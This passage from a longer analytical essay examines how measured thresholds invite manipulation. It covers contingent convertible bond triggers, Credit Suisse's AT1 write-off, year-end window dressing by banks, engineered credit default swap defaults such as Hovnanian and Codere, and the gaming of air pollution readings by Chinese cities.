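If the bond converts into 10 new shares, there is exactly one consistent outcome for every value of the assets. At the trigger price of 1, these shares are worth 10, the same as the bond, so conversion transfers no value between bondholders and shareholders, and expecting it cannot push the share price across the threshold. If the bond converts into 20 shares, bondholders gain at the shareholders' expense, so expecting conversion lowers the share price. If it converts into 5, bondholders lose, so expecting conversion raises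 the share price.

Sundaresan and Wang concluded that a share price trigger gives a unique price only if conversion transfers no value at the trigger. This condition is hard to meet with a real bond, whose value changes before it falls due. It also prevents CoCos from punishing shareholders for letting their bank get into trouble, which was one of their attractions. Prescott notes that such terms can even reward shareholders. In the example with 10 new shares and assets of 98, the old shares are worth 9 after conversion, compared with 8 without it.

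### Who gains from moving the price

With 20 new shares and assets of 105, conversion leaves the bondholders with 16.7 instead of 10 and the old shareholders with 8.3 instead of 15. The bondholders therefore want to push the price down to 1, and the shareholders want to keep it up.

A bondholder can try this without deceiving anyone about the bank's assets. Traders who expect the bond to survive will buy shares at any price below 1.50, so at first the bondholder has to sell against them. But anyone who starts to expect conversion will pay no more than 0.83 and will want to sell too. Once the share price touches 1, the bond converts and 0.83 becomes the correct price. Manipulators who push down a share price usually lose money because it recovers before they buy back the shares they sold, but in this case it does not recover.

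Bondholders can profit even from a temporary fall in the share price. *Contingent Capital with a Dual Price Trigger* (McDonald, 2011) gives a different example, in which a $1,000 bond converts into 20 shares if the share price drops below $50. The shares trade at $51, and a bondholder pushes the price down to $49 for long enough to cause conversion. When the price returns to $51, the 20 shares are worth $1,020.

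If the bond converted into only 19 shares, they would be worth $969, and the bondholder would lose money. The same manipulation would be profitable only if the true share price were above $52.63, and the bondholder would then have to push the price down further to reach the trigger. McDonald also warns against promising $1,000 worth of shares at the market price on the day of conversion, because this would give bondholders the same reason to drive the price down that holders of floating-price convertibles have.

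However, if bondholders get fewer shares, they lose money on conversion and shareholders gain, as in the example with 5 new shares, and there may then be no consistent price. Bondholders would also have a reason to hold the price up, but they would have to do so until the bond matured, and if they failed even once, the bond would convert.

McDonald proposed a second condition, that an index of financial companies' shares must also be low. A trader would find it much harder to move a whole index than the shares of one bank. But the bond would not help a bank that got into trouble while the rest of the industry was doing well. McDonald intended this, reasoning that such a bank should be able to fail.

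### The dispute over multiple prices

The worked example assumes that all trading happens at a single moment. Glasserman and Nouri (2016), in *Market-Triggered Changes in Capital Structure*, found that multiple equilibria can arise when trading happens at separate dates, but that continuous trading largely rules them out. This is because the price begins to reflect the conversion before it happens.

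In the case with 20 new shares, suppose the assets start at 130 and lose value gradually. After conversion each share is worth (A − 80)/30, which equals 1 when the assets are worth 110. If trading is continuous and everyone sees the conversion coming, the share price can't jump when the bond converts. So if conversion waited until the assets were worth 105, the shares would be worth 0.83 both immediately before and immediately after it. But the price would already have fallen past 1, and the bond should have converted earlier. The bond must therefore convert when the assets reach 110. As the assets approach 110, the share price falls towards 1, although at that level the shares would be worth 2 if the bond could never convert.

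This argument works when conversion hurts shareholders. If conversion helps them, Glasserman and Nouri agree with Sundaresan and Wang that there may be no equilibrium.

Sundaresan and Wang published their paper in the *Journal of Finance* in 2015. In 2019 the same journal published a correction, *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, in which Pennacchi and Tchistyi identify an error that invalidates the paper's first theorem. They also build a model that satisfies the original assumptions and has a single share price for a wider range of conversion terms, including terms that penalise shareholders.

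Their 2015 draft adds that a bond with no repayment date can have a unique price even when conversion helps shareholders or the bank simply writes the bond off. In those cases, a fixed repayment at the end of the bond's life destroys the equilibrium. This matters in practice because international rules require the most important class of CoCos, Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, to have no repayment date. Of 187 CoCos issued between 2009 and 2015, 57.5 percent had none.

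The correction makes share price triggers look more workable than they did in 2010, at least when prices move smoothly. But stock exchanges close at night and at weekends, and news about a failing bank often arrives all at once. Sundaresan and Wang argued that sudden jumps in asset values make the problem worse, and Glasserman and Nouri's own results allow multiple equilibria when trading is not continuous. Even when there is a unique price, the bond can convert earlier than the contract seems to imply. With 20 new shares, it converts when the assets are worth 110 and the bank still has capital of 20. Someone reading the contract might expect conversion only when capital had fallen to 10, the value of 10 shares at the trigger price of 1.

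### Laboratory markets

Douglas Davis, Oleg Korenok and Edward Simpson Prescott tested price triggers in laboratory markets where people traded an asset for real stakes. In one version, the asset's value changed automatically if its price crossed a threshold, and the researchers compared this with a market that had no conversion. In another, a participant playing the regulator watched the price and decided whether to intervene. In a third, the regulator also saw the results of a prediction market in which traders bet on whether the regulator would intervene. The intervention raised the asset's value in some sessions and lowered it in others.

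According to Prescott's summary, the automatic trigger pulled prices away from the asset's underlying value whether conversion raised or lowered that value. The asset also ended up less often with the traders who valued it most. Conversion often happened when the underlying value did not justify it, and for some ranges of values it did so more than half the time.

When conversion lowered the asset's value, as it does when a CoCo heavily dilutes existing shareholders, the errors clustered just above the trigger, where the theory predicts multiple equilibria (assets of 100 to 110 in the worked example). Prescott suggests that these errors may be tolerable because a bank just above the trigger is nearly weak enough to need the capital anyway. The experiments are good evidence that people find these prices confusing, but they do not measure how hard real bondholders would try to force a conversion.

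### When supervisors watch the price

A supervisor with discretion could use the share price as a warning without tying any action to it, but the price would be ambiguous, as it is for a board that watches its company's share price. In the bank above, a share price of 1.30 could mean that the assets are worth 103, or that they are worth 97 and traders expect a rescue worth 6 to shareholders. If traders expected no rescue, assets of 97 would produce a price of 0.70, and the supervisor could tell the two cases apart.

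A prediction market might help, in which traders could also buy a contract that pays 1 if the supervisor intervenes and nothing otherwise. If the shares trade at 1.30 and the contract at close to 1, the traders must believe that the assets are worth only 97. Prescott shows that a rule using both prices can restore a unique equilibrium in simple models. But the contract would give traders another reason to influence the supervisor's decision.

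McDonald points out that a mechanical price trigger can also fail if investors expect the government to save the bank and leave shareholders with something, because the share price may then stay too high for the bond to convert.

### How Credit Suisse's bonds lost their value

Banks have largely avoided these problems by not using share price triggers. Every CoCo issued up to late 2015 used a capital ratio as a trigger, with 7 percent a typical threshold, and many also gave the supervisor a role. The largest test of this arrangement came in March 2023, when Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, collapsed.

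Credit Suisse had AT1 bonds with a face value of about CHF 16.5 billion. Under their contracts, the bank would write them down to zero, rather than convert them into shares, in either of two situations. The first, a "Contingency Event", depended on the capital ratio of the whole Credit Suisse group. The threshold was 7 percent for the high-trigger bonds sold since 2017 and lower for older ones. The second, a "Viability Event", depended on whether the bank needed extraordinary help to survive.

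Credit Suisse's capital ratio never came close to the 7 percent threshold. The bank reported a ratio of 14.1 percent at the end of 2022, so it could have lost about half its capital before reaching the threshold. Investors were much more pessimistic, valuing the bank's shares at CHF 11 billion at that date, about a quarter of the shareholders' equity in its accounts.

Credit Suisse was losing cash, but its reported losses were not large enough to use up its capital. The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) describes how a journalist's tweet in October 2022 started rumours that a big bank was about to fail. Customers soon withdrew more than CHF 100 billion. Withdrawals accelerated again in March 2023, after several American banks failed and Credit Suisse's largest shareholder ruled out investing more.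 The Swiss National Bank lent Credit Suisse over CHF 88 billion in emergency funds that month, which was not enough.

On Sunday, 19 March, the government announced that UBS would take over Credit Suisse, its smaller rival. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds. Shareholders received UBS shares worth about CHF 3 billion, although shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything.

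FINMA (2023) justified the order by saying that the government-guaranteed loans to Credit Suisse were extraordinary state support and therefore a Viability Event. It also relied on an emergency ordinance, which the government had amended the same day to let FINMA order such a write-off.

The basis risk here was very large, because the capital ratio measured whether the bank had enough capital under the rules, while the threat was a loss of confidence that led customers to withdraw their money. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) acknowledges that the bank met its capital requirements and that this did not stop the panic. A share price trigger would probably have taken effect earlier, but it is unclear whether that would have helped. Writing off a bond brings in no cash to pay depositors, and news of it might have frightened them further.

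### A capital ratio that depended on FINMA's permission

Nothing in the official findings suggests that Credit Suisse manipulated its group ratio to avoid the bonds' threshold. The inquiry did find a serious problem with the separate ratio of Credit Suisse AG, the group's main banking company, which owned many of the foreign subsidiaries.

In 2017 FINMA let Credit Suisse AG use a "regulatory filter" to cancel out the effect of a coming change in accounting rules, which would have reduced the capital that the company could report on account of its subsidiaries. FINMA expected the filter to be worth about CHF 8 billion. When the company first applied it, at the end of 2019, it was worth CHF 15.3 billion.

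Without the filter, the company's capital ratio would have fallen from 10 percent at the end of 2019 to 5 percent in the third quarter of 2022, well below the regulatory minimum. FINMA would then have had to demand new capital earlier, when the bank might have raised it more easily. An audit firm also found that Credit Suisse AG had substantially overestimated the value of its subsidiaries in 2019 and 2021. The overestimates may have been an honest mistake, since such subsidiaries have no market price.

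The filter was lawful, and the company disclosed it, though in a form outsiders could hardly understand. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee still considered the filter inappropriate. It shows how a choice of definition can keep a reading on the preferred side of a threshold. The regulator that enforced the threshold had approved the definition.

### The dispute over the Viability Event

About 3,000 investors challenged the write-off, in roughly 360 cases. On 1 October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled for the bondholders in one of them and revoked FINMA's order. The court's press release, *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025), explains that there had been no Viability Event because Credit Suisse still had enough capital. The state support gave the bank cash but did not directly add to its capital.

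cdbf.ch's *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (2025), a legal commentary, describes the two contract clauses at issue. One applied if the bank received extraordinary state support that improved its capital, and the other if writing off the bonds was necessary to keep the bank from insolvency. The court read both narrowly and held that the write-off had to meet a need for capital. It also noted that Credit Suisse had written in an email at 4:24 that Sunday afternoon that the bonds' terms did not allow a write-off.

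The court then asked whether the law permitted the order even though the contract did not. It found the existing banking statutes too vague to justify taking investors' property and held that the emergency provision violated the constitution in several respects.

The commentary criticises the court for separating cash from capital too sharply. Depositors were leaving because they feared future losses, and the authorities believed that only a large injection of capital could restore confidence. UBS supplied that capital by taking over the bank. To make the terms acceptable to UBS, the authorities provided a cushion of about CHF 25 billion, with CHF 16 billion from writing off the bonds and CHF 9 billion from a state guarantee. The commentary also argues that investors can hardly have been surprised, since the bonds were trading at around 30 percent of face value before that weekend.

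These are good reasons for wanting the write-off, but they do less to show that the contract allowed it. A low price is weak evidence of what the contract meant, because investors might also have feared an ordinary bankruptcy. The cushion also gave the Swiss authorities a conflict of interest. If the bonds had survived, the takeover might have collapsed or the state might have had to offer a larger guarantee, so the authorities had a strong financial reason to want the bonds gone. They also decided whether to grant the support that FINMA treated as the trigger.

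FINMA used its discretion to interpret the contract, and the government revised the rules on the day it needed them. The authorities announced openly what they were doing and were trying to prevent a banking crisis, so the write-off was not manipulation in the sense of a false reading. For a bondholder, though, such decisions can be as costly as a manipulated ratio and even harder to predict.

FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, and the appeal was still pending as of late October 2026. Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* reports that the Supreme Court suspended the ruling in the meantime, so the bonds remain worthless. The lower court had not yet decided whether anyone must restore the bonds or pay compensation.

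In September 2026 the Supreme Court sided with the government in a related case, upholding an order that cut Credit Suisse bankers' bonuses and criticising the lower court for reading banking law too narrowly (Bloomberg, *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*). *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026), a commentary in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, treats the ruling as encouraging for the government in the AT1 dispute. The ruling is only a modest clue to the outcome of that dispute, because bonuses paid out of a rescue raise different questions from bondholders' property rights.

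Bondholders have had less success abroad. In July 2026, a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim against Switzerland for about $370 million, ruling that the country was immune because it had acted as a regulator, according to Bluewin's *U.S. Court of Appeals Dismisses AT1 Lawsuit Against Switzerland*.

The dispute would probably have been different in Britain or the European Union. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that legislation there gives the authorities power to write down AT1 bonds, so the contracts do not need a clause like Credit Suisse's. This makes the power clearer, but investors still have to predict how the authorities will use it.

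### Banks that shrink at the end of the year

The best evidence that banks deliberately adjust the measurements regulators use concerns a capital surcharge on the world's largest banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, designed the surcharge because a very large bank's failure would do more damage than a small one's.

Each bank receives a score that reflects its size, its complexity, its links with other banks and similar features. The scores fall into bands, and a bank in a higher band needs more capital. At one threshold, 330 points, the surcharge rises from 1.5 percent to 2 percent of risk-weighted assets. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, dropping from 335 points to 325 would reduce the capital requirement by $2.5 billion.

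Most figures in the score have traditionally described the bank on a single day, at the end of its financial year, and many are easy to change for a short time. Banks lend and borrow large sums through repos, which are short-term loans secured by bonds and often last only a day or a week. A bank can let some of these expire at the end of December and replace them in January.

Economists at the European Central Bank and the Bank for International Settlements found that large European banks shrink at year-end, particularly in repos, and grow again soon afterwards. Banks with more to gain from a lower score tend to shrink more. Economists at the US Federal Reserve found that the largest American banks reduce their derivatives in the last quarter, which also lowers their scores. People in finance call this window dressing.

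Banks also have other reasons to be small on 31 December, since some European taxes and levies depend on the year-end balance sheet and customers may do less business over the holidays. But those reasons would affect banks whether or not they faced the surcharge. The larger reductions among banks with more to gain suggest that the surcharge causes part of the pattern.

The year-end figures are correct, so this is manipulation through timing. Each score compares a bank with the total for a group of large banks, so when one bank shrinks for a few days, the others' scores rise slightly. Customers who rely on repos may also find it harder or more expensive to borrow around the end of the year.

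In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed basing most of the score on averages over the year. If a bank cuts its repos by 20 percent for ten days that include 31 December, its year-end figure falls by 20 percent, but its daily average over the year falls by only about 0.5 percent. To lower the average by 20 percent, the bank would have to do less of this business all year, which would reduce the damage from its failure. But banks would have to collect and check reliable figures far more often, including for activities they previously had to measure only once a year.

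## Credit default swaps and defaults arranged to trigger payment

A credit default swap is a contract much like insurance against a borrower's default. The buyer pays regular premiums, and the seller promises to compensate the buyer if a named company or government fails to pay its debts. Someone who owns a company's bonds can use a swap to limit their losses, but a buyer doesn't need to own any bonds, and many are betting on a default. The company is not a party to the contract and neither pays nor receives anything when the swap pays out, so buyers and sellers can both try to buy its help.

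### Who decides that a borrower has defaulted

Most swaps use standard terms written by a trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA). The terms list the "credit events" that oblige the seller to pay, such as bankruptcy. For North American companies, another is still owing at least $1 million in missed payments when any grace period ends.

A buyer who thinks this has happened can ask a Determinations Committee to rule on it. The committee consists of ten dealers and five investors, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2018). These firms trade swaps themselves. If they find a credit event has occurred, an auction sets a price for the company's debt, and the seller pays the difference between that price and face value. At an auction price of 60 cents on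 the dollar, a swap covering $100 of debt pays $40. The auction price usually reflects the price of the company's cheapest eligible bond.

A missed payment is meant to indicate that the borrower can't pay, but a company with plenty of cash can miss a payment on purpose. Companies usually avoid this because a default can allow all their lenders to demand repayment at once. However, lenders often gain that right only after a much larger missed payment than the $1 million that triggers the swaps, as the law firm Kramer Levin points out in *Nonconventional CDS Credit Events Part 2*. A company can therefore trigger the swaps without putting the rest of its borrowing at risk.

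### Paying the borrower to default

Suppose a fund has paid $10 million for swaps covering $100 million of a company's debt. After a default, the debt would sell for 60 cents on the dollar, so the fund would receive $40 million. The fund offers the company a five-year loan of $100 million at 5 percent interest, when other lenders want 10 percent. In return, the company must pay the interest on one of its bonds late.

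The loan saves the company $5 million a year, which is worth about $19 million today if future savings are discounted at 10 percent a year. The fund gives up the same amount, so its net gain is 40 − 10 − 19 = $11 million. The swap sellers lose $30 million net of the premium they received, and this loss pays for both the company's savings and the fund's profit.

The sellers could make a rival offer. A default would cost them $40 million, so together they could pay the company up to that much to prevent it. But if 20 firms had each sold an equal share, each would save only $2 million by preventing the default and would prefer to let the others pay, which gives a single large buyer an advantage over many small sellers.

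The bargain works less well with a healthy company, whose bonds might sell for 95 cents on the dollar even after a brief default. The swaps would then pay only $5 million. Matt Levine, in Bloomberg View's *Blackstone May Do Its Cleverest CDS Trade Again*, described a way around this, where the company issues a new bond with a very low interest rate. If investors want a 10 percent return, a bond that pays 5 percent a year for 22 years is worth only about 56 cents on the dollar, even if the company is sound. If that bond sets the auction price, the swaps pay 44 cents on the dollar.

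### Codere pays two days too late

In 2013 Codere, a Spanish gambling company, was trying to restructure about €1 billion of debt after six quarterly losses in a row. GSO Capital Partners, the credit investment arm of the private equity firm Blackstone, bought some of Codere's bonds, along with swaps covering €25 million to €30 million of its debt. In June, GSO and another fund took over a €100 million bank loan to Codere and gave the company six more months to repay it. Ruhle, Childs and Miecamp report in *Blackstone Unit Wins in No-Lose Codere Trade* (2013) that the new terms required Codere to repay the loan if it made a bond interest payment due on 15 August.

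Codere let the bond's 30-day grace period run out and paid two days later. On 18 September the Determinations Committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa ruled that a failure to pay had occurred (*Codere Finance (Luxembourg) S.A*, 2013). The auction price was 54.5 cents, so GSO received roughly €11 million to €14 million. Swap buyers received $197 million in total.

Codere's late payment was manipulation to trigger the swaps, but the committee ruled correctly, because Codere had missed the deadline. Codere was also in serious trouble. Its bonds had traded at 55 cents on the dollar the day before the interest was due, so the late payment hardly changed how much the swaps paid. It mainly changed the timing, which mattered a great deal for swaps that would soon expire, and most of GSO's were due to expire within the year.

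### Hovnanian agrees not to pay its own subsidiary

Hovnanian, an American homebuilder, had bonds to repay in 2019. An earlier agreement prevented it from using its cash to repay most of them, so it needed new loans. Ryan Mollett, a manager at GSO, started planning a deal in February 2017. Two months earlier, the radio company iHeartCommunications had withheld a payment it owed to one of its own subsidiaries, for reasons unrelated to swaps, and the Determinations Committee had ruled that this was a failure to pay.

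Hovnanian announced its agreement with GSO on 28 December 2017. It worked as follows:

1. GSO provided new financing at below-market rates, including a loan of $132.5 million at 5 percent.
2. A Hovnanian subsidiary bought $26 million of the company's 8 percent bonds.
3. Hovnanian promised not to pay the subsidiary the interest due on 1 May 2018. Half a year's interest at 8 percent on $26 million is $1.04 million, just enough to trigger the swaps.
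4. Hovnanian issued new bonds that paid only 5 percent and did not fall due until 2040. Their low price was meant to raise the payout.

Hovnanian had enough money to pay the subsidiary, and it would still pay the other holders of the 8 percent bonds. According to K&L Gates' *By Indirections Find Directions Out* (2018), GSO had bought swaps covering $333 million of debt. If the new bonds had sold for 56 cents in the auction, as in the example above, GSO would have received about $147 million.

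The hedge fund Solus Alternative Asset Management had taken the opposite position by selling protection on $260.5 million of debt. Solus also offered Hovnanian cheap financing, but its terms would put the company in default to Solus if any missed payment triggered the swaps. Hovnanian chose GSO's offer.

The dispute had already distorted the price of the swaps, which had become a bet on whether Hovnanian would accept GSO's offer. In November 2017, six months of protection cost about $20 per $100 of debt, although almost all of Hovnanian's bonds traded close to face value.

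Solus sued in January 2018, alleging market manipulation, and asked for an order to stop the deal. The court refused because money could compensate Solus for any loss and because ISDA could change its own contract to deal with engineered defaults. The court did not decide whether the deal was manipulation.

In April 2018, staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates much of the American derivatives market, warned in their *Statement on Manufactured Credit Events* that such events "may constitute market manipulation". They pointed out that traders price swaps on the assumption that companies try to avoid default.

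Hovnanian missed the payment on 1 May as planned. GSO and Solus settled on 30 May, as reported in Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Solus Settle Fight Over Hovnanian CDS Trade* (2018). Hovnanian paid the interest within the grace period, so no credit event occurred. Solus dropped its lawsuit before any court had ruled on whether the arrangement was legal. Hovnanian kept the financing GSO had provided as a reward for defaulting.

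### Refinancings that leave swaps with no debt

A seller of swaps wants the opposite result and can sometimes get it by moving the company's debt to another legal entity. A swap covers the debt of a particular named entity. If that entity repays its debts and a subsidiary does the new borrowing, the swap may have nothing left to cover, even if the business is as weak as before. Traders call such swaps "orphaned".

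McClatchy, an American newspaper publisher, announced a refinancing of this kind in April 2018. Chatham Asset Management, a hedge fund that had apparently sold swaps on McClatchy, agreed to lend $418.5 million to a new subsidiary, and the plan would have moved most of the parent company's debt there. Kramer Levin's *Opportunistic CDS Strategies Available to CDS Protection Sellers Part II* reports that the swaps lost almost 70 percent of their value within hours and that this effect may have been unintentional.

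McClatchy later changed the plan and offered $310 million of new bonds from the parent company. Bloomberg's *McClatchy Hands Win to CDS Buyers as It Tweaks Debt Deal* reports, citing people familiar with the deal, that hedge funds that had bought swaps offered to buy some of these bonds. Swap buyers and sellers were now both willing to lend to McClatchy, partly to benefit their swap positions. The buyers' efforts proved worthwhile when McClatchy went bankrupt in February 2020 and the committee prepared an auction to settle the swaps.

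Stonegate, Britain's largest pub operator, completed a refinancing in 2024 that left credit default swaps on the company without any debt to cover, at least at first. It sold more than £2 billion of bonds, but the entity named in the swaps did not guarantee them. The price of one year's protection fell from 3.26 percent of the insured debt to 0.94 percent. Analysts quoted in Bloomberg's *Stonegate Deal Threatens to Nullify Credit Default Swaps, Preventing Hedging* (2024) disagreed about whether Stonegate would add the guarantee later, as it had after a similar deal in 2020. Nothing in the report suggests that sellers of the swaps arranged this.

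### Were these lawful bargains between informed parties?

Blackstone defended the Codere deal as a rescue. *Blackstone responds to Jon Stewart* (Primack, 2013) reports that a restructuring required the consent of 75 percent of bondholders, many of whom held swaps that paid more if Codere defaulted. They had little reason to agree until the swaps had paid out. Without a deal, Codere would probably have gone bankrupt, which would have triggered the swaps anyway.

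In the Hovnanian case, GSO Capital Partners (2018) argued that nobody had deceived anyone or broken a contract. It said that Hovnanian had published the terms, including the planned default, that ISDA's rules allowed buyers of swaps to do business with the borrower, and that Codere and iHeart had already shown that such defaults could happen. It also described Solus as an experienced investor that had itself tried to influence Hovnanian and failed.

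*Fully Clothed CDS* (2013), a post on the law blog Credit Slips, accepted that the Codere trade met the contract's terms but suggested challenging it under the duty of good faith, which courts read into many contracts. GSO's lawyers cited a 2017 New York decision that rejected a similar argument about self-serving conduct by a party to a swap.

There are also reasons to doubt that everyone was informed. Solus began selling its swaps in November 2016, more than a year before Hovnanian published the deal. Hovnanian disclosed that GSO had bought swaps but apparently did not say how many. Swaps on Hovnanian's debt were part of an index covering 100 companies, so some investors were exposed to the deal without choosing to bet on Hovnanian.

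Sellers can charge more if they expect engineered defaults, but bondholders who want ordinary insurance then pay for that risk too. The defence is much stronger for Codere, where the loan may have prevented a bankruptcy, than for Hovnanian, which had other offers of financing.

### The 2019 contract change

ISDA responded in July 2019 with the *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement*, which adds a condition to its standard contract. A missed payment does not trigger payment on the swap if it neither results from nor causes a deterioration in the borrower's creditworthiness or financial condition. The condition covers companies and banks but not governments, and it applies to older swaps only if the parties sign up to it.

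In March 2019, ISDA circulated draft guidance listing signs that a default was arranged (ISDA 2019). These include a deal intended to trigger swaps, a borrower with enough cash to pay, and a missed payment that affects only the borrower's own affiliates. Hovnanian's planned default had all of these features and would almost certainly fail the new test.

The draft might still allow a deal like Codere's. It permits a deliberately missed payment in a genuine restructuring if creditors with swaps would otherwise be likely to block the restructuring and the company would probably go bankrupt. This exception seems sensible, but it gives a fund that wants to trigger its swaps a reason to present its deal as a rescue.

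The committee has to judge why a payment was missed, and under the draft no single sign is decisive. Robert Pickel, a former chief executive of ISDA who testified for Solus, had warned that the market needed a clear rule and that banning engineered defaults would require a subjective inquiry into the borrower's intentions. ISDA accepted some uncertainty and pointed out that it could deter these deals. In the earlier example, a 50 percent chance of rejection would reduce the fund's expected payout from $40 million to $20 million, barely more than the $19 million cost of the cheap loan. But the uncertainty also affects honest buyers, and it gives more power to committee members who may have money at stake.

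ISDA also made it harder to inflate payouts with specially designed bonds. Under the rules described in Mondaq's *Decision Time for the ISDA 2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Events Protocol*, a bond issued for less than 95 percent of its face value may count for less than its full face value when the swaps settle. The new condition does not stop refinancings that orphan swaps, because no payment is missed.

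Regulators were slower to act. American and British agencies issued a joint statement of concern in June 2019 but announced no specific measures, according to A&O Shearman's *US and UK Regulators Issue Joint Statement*. In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule against manipulating security-based swaps or the payments due under them.

Later problems have mostly concerned other parts of the contract. After the French car rental company Europcar defaulted, bids in the January 2021 auction exceeded the supply of bonds, and buyers of swaps who owned no bonds received nothing, according to Insurance Journal's *French Car Rental Firm's Credit Insurance Woes Send Warning to Speculators* (2021). In 2025 the committee split over whether a restructuring at the packaging company Ardagh had become a credit event before its completion on 12 November, according to Jones Day's *Important Guidance on Restructuring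 Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (2025). An outside panel had to decide for the first time in almost a decade, so no such panel had yet ruled on the 2019 condition. The condition's deterrent effect is hard to measure because funds do not announce the deals they decide against.

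## Air pollution readings and emergency alerts in Chinese cities

In the 2000s, China's national government judged city officials partly by how many days a year their city's air met a set standard. The cities ran the monitors and reported the readings themselves. Cities later adopted emergency plans that restricted factories and traffic when forecast pollution reached an alert level, and a city that issued an alert bore the cost. Officials therefore had reasons to want low readings and some means of producing them. Between 2012 and 2016, the national government took over much of the measurement, so researchers can compare readings from before and after the change.

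### Counting blue-sky days

Each city calculated a daily Air Pollution Index from 0 to 500. Sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres wide) were each scored, and the highest score became the day's index. A day at 100 or below was a "blue-sky day". For PM10, an index of 100 meant 150 micrograms per cubic metre, three times the World Health Organization's daily guideline.

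Officials were evaluated partly on the yearly count of these days. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) gives the formula for 2006 to 2010. A city whose share of blue-sky days was p earned 20 × (p − 30%)/55% points for air quality, up to a maximum of 20 points at 85 percent. One more blue-sky day was thus worth about 0.1 points to a city below the maximum. According to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, the award for "model" cities also depended on blue-sky days, requiring 80 percent from 2003 and 85 percent from 2007.

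### Beijing changes its stations

In 2008, Steven Andrews, an American environmental consultant, challenged Beijing's reports of cleaner air every year since 1998. He concluded, in a passage quoted by Time, that the rising number of blue-sky days came from irregularities in monitoring and reporting, not from less polluted air.

Beijing had calculated its index from the same seven stations until the end of 2005. In 2006 it dropped the two most polluted, both near heavy traffic, from the calculation and added three that were further from main roads. In 2008 it added three more in cleaner suburbs. By Andrews's calculation, 38 of the blue-sky days in 2006 would have failed the standard with the old stations, according to The New Republic's *Is Beijing Fudging Its Pollution Numbers?*

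Beijing's environment bureau admitted moving stations but denied any intention to deceive. In Boyd and Meng's *Battle of the blue skies*, Wei Fusheng, a former chief engineer of the national monitoring centre, offers an innocent explanation. He says the city was spreading into the suburbs, and that monitors should normally stand 50 to 100 metres from a road so that passing traffic does not dominate the readings. Those reasons could justify the new locations, but not comparing the new counts with the old ones as if the stations had stayed in place.

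The readings near the threshold are harder to explain without manipulation. In *Seeing Through the Smog*, Andrews found that in the first years of reporting, cities reported an index slightly below the limit about as often as one slightly above it.

| City | Early year | Days at 96–100 | Days at 101–105 | Later year | Days at 96–100 | Days at 101–105 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Beijing | 2001 | 12 | 12 | 2007 | 57 | 5 |
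| Xi'an | 2000 | 21 | 20 | 2007 | 48 | 0 |
| Chongqing | 2001 | 24 | 28 | 2003 | 56 | 1 |
| Shenyang | 2000 | 16 | 12 | 2003 | 77 | 1 |

Moving stations to cleaner places would lower readings across the whole range, but would not by itself pile them up below 100. Andrews also found that Beijing's pile-up disappeared when the index was recalculated from the old set of stations. That would happen if somebody had been adjusting the numbers to bring the official average under the limit, because the same adjustments would not line up with the threshold in an average from a different set of stations.

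Meanwhile, the national government had relaxed the standard itself, doubling the permitted annual average of nitrogen dioxide from 40 to 80 micrograms in 2000. In 2005 no city exceeded the new limit, though 22 percent of those in the national ranking exceeded the old one. Andrews notes that the ministry's website still linked to the 1996 limits.

### A break in the data from half the cities

Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily pollutant levels for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010 and applied McCrary's density test. They needed the underlying levels because the index can suggest manipulation where there is none. For sulphur dioxide, one index point covers 2 micrograms below 100 but 6.5 micrograms above it, so unmanipulated readings would be about three times as dense just above 100 as just below it.

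For PM10, which caused about three-quarters of failed days, Ghanem and Zhang's main test found a suspicious break in 61 cities, or 55 percent of those tested. Chance alone would produce about six. They found no comparable evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day passed.

Some cities did cut pollution at short notice, by shutting factories or requiring cleaner fuel when they were short of their annual target. Such measures could push many days below the limit. But no city can control its air precisely enough to reach 149 micrograms rather than 151, because wind and thousands of separate polluters also affect the result. Real cuts should therefore produce a smooth hump in the distribution of readings below the threshold, while a sharp break at the threshold suggests that the reported figures were manipulated.

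Officials could lower a city's reported PM10 average without inventing numbers. A valid daily average required only 12 hours of data, so a city could discard the worst hours and blame faulty equipment. Ghanem and Zhang also compared pairs of similar cities and found that suspicious reports were most likely on days with little wind, which let pollution build up, and good visibility, which made the public less likely to notice a false figure.

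The test would miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*, used a statistical model to estimate that manipulation accounted for between 4 and 16.8 percent of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year. In a year with 285 blue-sky days, as in 2009, this would be 11 to 48 days.

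### What happened when the data went straight to Beijing

China replaced the old index in 2012 with a stricter Air Quality Index (AQI), which included PM2.5, the finer particles that do the most harm to health. It also automated the monitoring network so that stations sent hourly readings to the national government and the public at the same time, and a city could no longer edit them first. Software flagged any station whose readings did not match those of nearby stations.

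Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from shortly before and after the switch to automated monitoring at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms, or 35 percent of the average level after the switch.

A jump could also mean that the air got worse or that the instruments changed. Greenstone and colleagues checked these explanations in several ways:

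- Satellites measure how much sunlight the particles in the air block, and no city official can alter that measurement. It showed no jump at automation. Neither did the readings from monitors at US consulates in five Chinese cities.
- Temperature, rain, humidity and wind did not change abruptly either.
- The stations kept the same equipment and method for PM10. Most of the money went on new instruments for other pollutants.
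- Cities could automate early, so some might have picked a date that hid their earlier underreporting. In the 84 cities that switched on the official deadline, the jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms.
- The new system required 20 hours of data for a daily average instead of 12, but this change could not by itself produce the jump.

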